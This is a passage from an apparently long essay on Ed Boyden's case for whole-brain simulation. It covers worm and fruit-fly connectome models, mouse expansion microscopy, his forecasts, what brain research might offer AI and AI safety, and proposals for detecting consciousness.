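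In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) reported that nobody had simulated the entire nervous system of any animal. The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* is a poor guide to how the activity of its neurons is related. It does not show the strength or timing of the connections, and neurons also influence one another through peptides, small signalling molecules that can act without a synapse. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt at a simulation, had good information about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but few measurements of how one neuron affects another. Haspel and colleagues concluded that the available data "was the limiting factor all along".

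This is the strongest evidence for Boyden's view that wiring is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the missing data are molecular. Haspel and colleagues propose to treat each neuron as a box that turns inputs into an output, and to find each box's rule by stimulating neurons and recording the rest. The worm has about 90,000 pairs of neurons to test, counting each direction separately, and they estimate that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. They leave open how much of the cells' biophysics a model would need. Boyden coauthored this plan, so he presumably thinks it could achieve a lot without a full map of the molecules, although in his 2024 essay he wants to combine the plan with such a map.

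Later work has covered parts of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers the neurons mainly responsible for its most common movements. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) notes that the functions of many of the 302 neurons are still unknown. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, though some features of the wiring predict activity well, particularly in the circuits for movement.

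### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, so it should be a harder case. In October 2024, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published a connectome of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The completed version has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections above a minimum strength, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

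On the same day, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published a simulation of 127,400 of these neurons. Every neuron in it obeys the same equation,

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

where v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. With no input, the voltage drifts back to rest. When a connected neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the connection excites and downwards if it inhibits, and the change fades within milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The 0.275 is the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust. They ignored the neurons' shapes and nearly all their molecules, apart from a prediction of which chemical signal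 each neuron releases.

Researchers activated a fly's simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to eat. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Next they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it had ruled out, 4 did. That is 95 per cent accuracy, but guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because most types had no effect. The more impressive result is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent were right, or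 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

Some of the simulation's predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the simulation, these neurons discouraged feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

A model this crude should have failed badly if the fly's feeding reflex depended on the fine details of its molecules. Wiring plus a very simple model of the neuron predicts a good deal here, so Boyden's case for molecules looks weaker in the fly than in the worm. But the fly test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about feeding and grooming, and they do not trust the model's exact firing rates, whereas researchers have tried to use the worm's wiring to explain activity throughout its nervous system.

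The simulation's mistakes also fit Boyden's idea of a constructive failure, since one of them led to a missing molecular mechanism. The simulation wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea had no role in feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through peptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to make peptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

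### Fifty models with the same wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues took a different approach to what the wiring leaves out. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring fixed which neurons connect to which and how many synapses they share, leaving 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in video clips, rather than by measuring them in flies.

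They repeated this 50 times and compared the ten best models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Together, these models correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. They also identified the two well-known families of cells that respond to the direction of motion. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted light and dark preferences correctly, but did poorly on direction. Models that were trained but had only a rough diagram of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

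So both the data and an idea of what the circuit is for were essential. This supports Krakauer and colleagues' case for studying behaviour first. Lappalainen and colleagues also point out that many networks with very different wiring can perform the same task, so an engineer who wants a motion detector does not need the fly's wiring.

The 50 models did not all agree. For one type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies, some models correctly predicted a preference for upward motion, some predicted downward, and some predicted no preference. The upward models performed best at the task, but their average error was less than half a per cent below that of the downward ones, so wiring and task together barely distinguished two opposite answers. Recording from that one cell type was enough to choose between them, and it also settled the behaviour of two other types that feed into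 it. A small amount of the right activity data can evidently resolve much of what wiring and task leave uncertain, which is encouraging for the recording part of Boyden's experiment.

Perturbing cells matters for a similar reason. Network studies of the fly's wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) instead finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest. According to the paper, settling how far signals travel will take experiments that perturb the brain.

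### When a good prediction explains something

In his 2024 essay, Boyden mentions software that tries to forecast a brain's activity from its past activity alone. Even if the forecasts were accurate, researchers still wouldn't know how the brain produced the activity. Haspel and colleagues worry that a model might capture correlations but get the causes wrong, and they call prediction only the first step.

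Shiu and colleagues' simulation did better than that in one case. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. To explain the difference, the team identified three apparently inhibitory neurons that also link the second group to the grooming neuron. When they silenced these three in the simulation, the second group activated the grooming neuron. This explanation can be tested in a fly, though nobody had yet done so.

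Wiring can sometimes suggest an explanation without simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections of six cell types in the fly that they belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction. This is close to Boyden's recommendation to map first and hypothesize afterwards, except that the map showed wiring and not molecules.

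### A thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse

In mammals, the recent progress is in mapping. For *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google took a piece of mouse cortex measuring about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and expanded it about 16 times in each direction. They then imaged it with a standard type of light microscope in six and a half hours.

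To check the method, two people traced 37 stretches of axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's pulses, without seeing a marker that showed the true path. They made one error in 880 micrometres, or about 1.1 per millimetre. Because this rate is based on a single error, the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even at 1.1 per millimetre, tracing an axon with four centimetres of branches would produce about 44 errors, so people or software would still have to check the result. At the same imaging speed, one microscope would need about nine months for a cubic millimetre and nearly 400 years for a whole mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, though many microscopes could share the work.

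Boyden cites this result as a sign that expansion can provide the wiring and the molecules together, and it does show that. Tavakoli and colleagues stained specific proteins in the same tissue in which they traced the neurons. They also trained software to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins, which suggests that the shapes of the cells contain some molecular information. But those two proteins are common markers of synapses, which makes them an easy case. The experiment was not designed to show whether a model of the mouse brain would predict better with molecules than without them. Testing this would require comparing two models of the same circuit, one with the molecular data and one without, on the same new experiments.

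### How much of the body to include

In 2019 Tyler Cowen asked Boyden whether simulating a brain would mean reproducing the body as well. Boyden replied that a single thought or feeling lasting several seconds might take place largely within the brain, so a simulation of the brain alone might run for a short time. Moods, memory and personality could depend more on the body. Gut microbes, for example, release molecules that can reach and affect the brain.

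Boyden's few seconds seem more plausible for a person sitting still than for a crawling worm, because the body matters sooner when an animal is moving. Haspel and colleagues want simulations of even the worm's basic movements to include its body and surroundings, since each muscle contraction changes what the worm senses next. The fly simulation avoided this problem by stopping at the motor neurons.

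### Forecasts and neuron counts

In his 2016 Edge essay, Boyden predicted that tools for mapping, watching and controlling neural circuits would probably be perfected, perhaps within five years and "definitely within fifteen". He thought researchers might also have a computational model of the worm by then. In a February 2026 interview, he suggested that a model of a cell or a small brain such as the worm's might take three to five years, and that good models of mammalian brains, perhaps including the human one, might take ten to fifteen. He called these numbers "just made up", but later said they were not entirely unreasonable.

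Both versions of the forecast for the worm allow until 2031, but the tools have taken longer than Boyden hoped. In 2019 he told SPIE's *Mapping the Mind* that he wanted expansion to reach single-molecule precision "in the next couple of years". In 2026 he said it looked as though the method might be precise nearly down to the scale of atoms, but his group was still working to bring each tool to its limits.

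The mammalian forecast is much bolder. Boyden describes the path from worm to fish to mouse to human as a series of jumps of roughly a thousandfold, which is about right:

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the previous animal |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 330 times |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 700 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 times |

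Boyden's dates leave between five and twelve years to get from the worm to the mouse, which has about 230,000 times as many neurons. It took 38 years to get from a wiring diagram of the worm to one of the fly, which has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm. At that rate, a wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which is only part of what Boyden wants, would arrive in the early 2060s.

Progress may well be faster than that, because software now does much of the tracing that people once did by hand. Boyden also expects other laboratories to take up the method once it has worked on one small brain, as thousands did with optogenetics. So if nobody has a convincing model of the worm by 2031, there will be little reason to expect one of the mouse by 2041.

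## What Boyden says brain research could give AI, 2019 to 2026

Boyden hopes that simulated brains will be useful outside neuroscience. In an early talk, printed as Worth's *Following the Brain Map*, he said that learning how brains compute might lead to new models of computation, and asked whether people could then build AI as sophisticated as the human mind. He was bolder by April, when he was asked what his tools might do for AI in *Ed Boyden, the neurotechnologist who hopes ‘to cure all disease’* (Lamb, 2019). He wanted to simulate a brain within ten years, starting with a small one, and thought success could revolutionise AI. He said the AI systems of the time could recognise faces and classify pictures, but had not produced a radical invention or a new form of art, and were not known for their ethical judgement.

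In his Core Memory interview of February 2026, Boyden discussed large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. He thought they might have more or less solved language but had probably not solved thought, since they seemed to make an error every week that a five-year-old would not make. He thought humans were still far better at finding entirely new ideas for real-world problems, and he asked whether a language model had built anything of the calibre of PCR or CRISPR, two inventions that transformed biology. He had not seen anyone propose a radically different design for AI, so he suggested that "a little bit of brain data could go a long way".

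He hedged all of this, saying that AI is not his core expertise and that he may be setting the bar too high. He sees language models doing amazing things in other fields, and his own group routinely uses AI, for example to calculate how a material will behave.

As in 2016, he presents brain research as only one possible route to better AI. He now thinks it could help because today's systems lack something that brains have. AI has changed a lot since February 2026, and some of what he thought was missing has begun to appear.

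### Errors that a five-year-old would not make

A strange error shows that a system reaches its answers differently from a person, but not that it isn't thinking. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that when someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, most five-year-olds say there is now more water, yet nobody concludes from this that five-year-olds cannot think.

The errors would matter more if they showed that language models can only repeat what they have read and cannot handle unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with small game-like environments that have no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, a month after Boyden's interview, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, so his doubts were reasonable at the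 time.

They are harder to defend now. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 99.9 per cent, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but only 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference of about 30 points suggests that the score depends a good deal on the software around the model. Even the lower score is far above any model's score in March.

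These scores show that AI developers made rapid progress on unfamiliar problems without first simulating a brain. OpenAI attributes its progress to its work on pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of data), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and alignment. A model that does very well on average can still fail on something easy, so the scores do not rule out childish errors elsewhere.

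### PCR, CRISPR and the search for new ideas

PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA stick to either end of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Each round can double the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion. Bacteria use CRISPR as a defence against viruses. Researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool, in which a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA for the enzyme to cut. The guide is easy to change, so researchers can aim the cut almost anywhere.

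Inventing CRISPR is a very demanding test of thought, since few biologists ever invent anything so important. It is also an odd test to apply to a single system, because many people contributed to CRISPR. On Conversations with Tyler in 2019, Boyden said that some found it while studying yogurt, others worked out the mechanism, others realised that it was programmable, and others made it work in human cells.

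Important ideas can also take years to recognise. Boyden told Core Memory that his group had the idea for expansion microscopy in 2007 but did not know it mattered. Reviewers later rejected nine of his first ten grant applications for it. If a language model had proposed an equally good idea in 2026, biologists might not yet recognise its importance.

Mathematics gives quicker answers, because people or a computer can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be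 completely new. Boyden had said that AI systems are good at filling in and extending what is in their training data, but that none seemed to do really well on problems outside it. That generalisation is no longer safe, at least in mathematics.

Boyden had made an exception, though, for contrived problems and those set as competitions. A famous conjecture is not contrived, but like a competition problem it has a precise question and a clear standard of success. PCR had neither when Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983. He was trying to identify a single letter of DNA, and had to notice that he had found something much more useful.

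AI still seems to be weak at that kind of noticing. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This is better evidence for Boyden's view than the fact that AI hasn't invented something like PCR, because Epoch AI compared the models with ordinary skilled researchers rather than with exceptional inventors.

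In biology, the closest answer to Boyden's question may be a gene editor. In *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR–Cas sequences*, Jeffrey Ruffolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained on proteins rather than ordinary text to generate new versions of the enzyme that cuts DNA in CRISPR editing. One of them edited DNA in human cells about as well as the standard enzyme, although the two differ by about 400 amino acids. *The tiling tree method*, from Boyden's group, similarly suggests that generative AI might yield proteins with features that natural ones lack. But the gene editor falls short of Boyden's bar, because people had already invented CRISPR editing and the model generated a new part for it.

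Boyden also told Core Memory that biology is hard for AI because much of what biologists know is never published. A laboratory may have bought a chemical from a company that later closed, or run a reaction in an unusually cold room without recording the temperature. A brilliant human who had only read the papers would have the same trouble. If that is what holds AI back in biology, better records and robots that run experiments would help more than a map of the cortex.

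His group's teaching raises another difficulty. *The tiling tree method* starts from the hypothesis that people can learn creativity like any other skill. It has them split all possible solutions into smaller and smaller sets, which is meant to push them past the ideas that come to mind first, where Epoch AI's models tended to stop. Following the procedure requires no knowledge of neurons, so a developer could try training a model to do the same. Boyden might answer that his students bring human brains to the exercise. When the diagram calls for a renewable energy source other than solar, something in the student's head has to come up with tides, and the procedure does not explain what. That is a fair point about explaining human creativity, but a machine might come up with tides in some other way.

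### What AI has already taken from the brain

In Big Think's *Hybrid Intelligence*, Boyden says that AI rests on concepts many decades old, which grew out of very simple observations about the brain. The basic unit of today's networks is an example. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. A modern version computes

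y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights that set how much each input counts, b shifts the threshold, and f turns the total into an output. Training adjusts the weights. The unit leaves out nearly everything Boyden wants to map, including the molecules, the shape of the cell and the timing of its pulses.

Boyden suggests that "a little bit of brain data" might help developers repeat this success. They scaled up one simple pattern enormously, and abilities emerged that few people had expected. Another pattern from the brain, scaled up in the same way, might produce other abilities.

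But the first success depended on much more than the pattern. Boyden himself said in 2019 that researchers had worked out much of the mathematics of deep learning by the 1990s, and that the later changes were largely in computing power and the amount of data. The AI researcher Richard Sutton draws a general lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in these fields kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power then beat those programs by a wide margin.

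Sutton's essay mainly argues against building human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb, into programs, though it is often read as an argument against studying brains. He wants programs that can make discoveries for themselves, and a fact about how brains learn might help with that. His own field, reinforcement learning, drew on the study of how animals learn from reward. His argument does count against copying finished circuits, such as the ones a fly uses to detect motion, into a machine that could learn to detect motion itself.

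The best-known case for neuroscience's value to AI comes from Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis and colleagues argue that engineers can get new methods from studying the brain, as well as evidence that an existing method is worth pursuing. One of their examples is replay. While an animal rests, its hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeats patterns of activity from recent experience. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games similarly stored its past moves and learned from random samples of them. Learning from them in order made the program unstable, because successive moments in a game are so alike.

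Long-Ji Lin described "experience replay" for learning programs in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats, so engineers did not need those recordings to reach the idea. Image recognition is a better example of a small amount of brain data contributing a lot to AI. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular places, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network he described in 1980, an ancestor of the networks that later learned to classify photographs.

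A theory from AI has also helped explain data from the brain. In 1988 Sutton published a method by which a program learns from the difference between the reward it expected and what happened next. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as this method would predict. They fire more when a reward is better than expected, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Here the theory came before the data, the reverse of the order Boyden prefers, though nobody could have tested the theory without electrodes.

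Zador and colleagues (2023), among them Marblestone and Kording, look to the brain for abilities that AI still lacks. In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, they propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to cope with the physical world as well as a real animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam. They reason that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on language, so the brain's best abilities may be ones that humans share with other animals. Middlebrooks (2025) reports in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* that Nayebi likewise calls generalised embodied intelligence the grand challenge for AI. Nayebi wants to compare models with animals in internal activity as well as behaviour. Since brains differ even within a species, a model should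 have to match a brain only about as closely as another brain of that species would.

This seems a more promising place to look than abstract reasoning, where AI has advanced quickly without new brain data. Energy use also seems promising, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sebastian Seung's start-up, Memazing, plans to build digital brains from maps of animal brains, and Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025) lists more energy-efficient AI among the possible results. To find out whether the maps help, someone would have to train two systems with the same computing power and data, one with a pattern taken from a brain and one without. If the system with the pattern performed better, that would be real evidence for Boyden's suggestion.

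How much of the brain anyone needs to map would still be an open question. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time and had no wiring diagram. If a little brain data is enough, an engineer may not need ground truth. But nobody knows in advance which bit of data will be useful, and a complete map would give people more places to look.

Either building intelligence or explaining it is possible without the other. If the brain turned out to be the "bag of tricks" described in Boyden's 2016 essay for Edge, engineers could simulate it without explaining intelligence. Developers of language models are already in a similar position, since they can build systems that prove theorems but cannot fully explain how they do it. These systems are a useful second example for anyone who wants to explain intelligence in general. Researchers can read and change every number in them, which nobody can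 do with a brain. A theory that fitted both would be more convincing than one drawn from brains alone.

### Could knowledge of the brain make AI safer?

In 2019 Boyden hoped that simulating the brain's computations might lead to an AI with ethical values. In 2026 he linked this hope to the worry that people might create something they cannot control. He suggested that if researchers understood what the brain does when it makes an ethical, empathetic or socially beneficial judgement, they might be able to reproduce it in a machine.

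An obvious objection is that brains also produce cruelty. Researchers have already found cells that make a mouse attack a glove, using the same tools that might reveal how a person makes a kind decision. Someone would have to decide which of the brain's judgements to copy, and neuroscience cannot settle that question. Suppose two people sincerely disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Perfect maps of their brains might explain how each reached their view, but would not show which of them is right.

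Boyden could set this problem aside and pursue a narrower goal. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not deceive or harm its users, but it is hard to make one act that way. A language model can describe kindness very well without being reliably kind. People's concern for others sometimes changes what they do, even when nobody is watching. If researchers knew how that works, they might build a similar mechanism into an AI and leave out the parts that produce rage or spite.

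It isn't clear that the parts can be separated. In the mouse experiment, fighting and mating engaged overlapping sets of neurons. Boyden gave a human example on Conversations with Tyler. Doctors treat depression by stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, and studies have found that stimulation there can also change how much people trust others and how well they drive. He said that the brain has a limited number of regions, while people do millions of things. A developer who copied the circuits for compassion might also copy other behaviors that those circuits support. Even an accurate copy would be only as reliable as a human being, and people who behave well among equals don't always behave well when nobody can stop them.

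Empathy may not be enough either. When Boyden said he would like a device that let people experience one another's states of mind, Cowen worried that it might make things worse, because people on Twitter see what others think and like them less. Boyden replied that people might need a new kind of empathy, with access to the unconscious processes that come before a conscious feeling. That might help where a quarrel rests on a misunderstanding, but two people who understand each other perfectly may still want the same piece of land.

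In the Big Think talk, Boyden also describes a different route to safety, "hybrid intelligence", in which people and AI work together instead of AI developing on its own. He thinks this is probably the best path. Devices would read information from the brain and write information back. The need for brain research is much clearer here, because anyone who writes signals into a brain needs to know what they will do. Reading signals may require less understanding. Boyden told Core Memory that researchers can already predict the words a person intends to speak, using older electrodes and enough machine learning, without a deep theory of how the brain produces speech. But linking people to a machine would not by itself make the machine's aims good, and it could give a badly behaved system direct access to someone's brain.

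### Looking for consciousness in a simulation

Boyden doesn't know whether a simulated brain would have experiences, because nobody can measure consciousness. "There's no consciousness meter", he told Cowen, adding that Cowen could not even be sure that Boyden was conscious. Now that people talk to machines at home, Boyden thinks a good conversation is no longer enough to settle whether a machine is conscious, and that researchers need to know something about what is going on inside it. The answer would have practical consequences, because people think that beings with experiences deserve justice, but they throw away a broken robot vacuum cleaner without hesitation.

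In 2019 Boyden suggested recording the brain in detail as a conscious experience begins. The brain state that accompanies the experience presumably has a cause in an earlier state that was not conscious, so a record of the change from one to the other might show what makes the difference. By 2026 he had also proposed searching a simulated brain for patterns of activity that have no link to behaviour. Neuroscientists mostly study behaviour, which ultimately means movement, but a person can daydream all morning without telling anyone or doing anything differently. Researchers could probe these patterns and investigate what kind of information processing they involve, which might lead to a theory of experience. To test the theory, they would produce the same pattern in the brains of human volunteers who had given informed consent, perhaps without surgery, and ask whether their experience changed.

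The proposal usefully ends in an experiment that could fail, but its first step needs a tighter definition. If the volunteers say that their experience changed, the pattern has affected their behaviour, because speaking is behaviour. So a pattern that could never affect behaviour could never pass the test, even if it were conscious. Boyden probably means activity that isn't affecting behaviour at the time but that a person could report later, as they could a daydream. Looking for such activity is sensible, but the search would also find much besides experience. An unconscious memory of a telephone number, for example, has no effect on behaviour until someone needs the number.

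Current tools can't do the last step either. A simulation could specify a pattern cell by cell, but stimulation from outside the head affects large groups of cells at once. One method from Boyden's group, temporal interference, uses two electric fields that alternate too fast for neurons to follow, say 2,000 and 2,010 times a second. Where the fields overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second, which neurons can follow. The method can reach deep into the brain, but it still affects many cells at once, since a cubic centimetre of human brain contains about 100 million neurons. Boyden hopes that holograms, which are three-dimensional patterns of light, will one day give each cell its own signal. That would require optogenetics, and in people, doctors have so far used it only in the eye.

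Even if the experiment worked, it would show only that a certain pattern changes experience in a human brain. The simulation in which researchers found the pattern might have no experiences. A language model would be even harder to judge because it may contain nothing that corresponds to the pattern, and researchers would then have to decide whether it had no experience or a different kind of experience.
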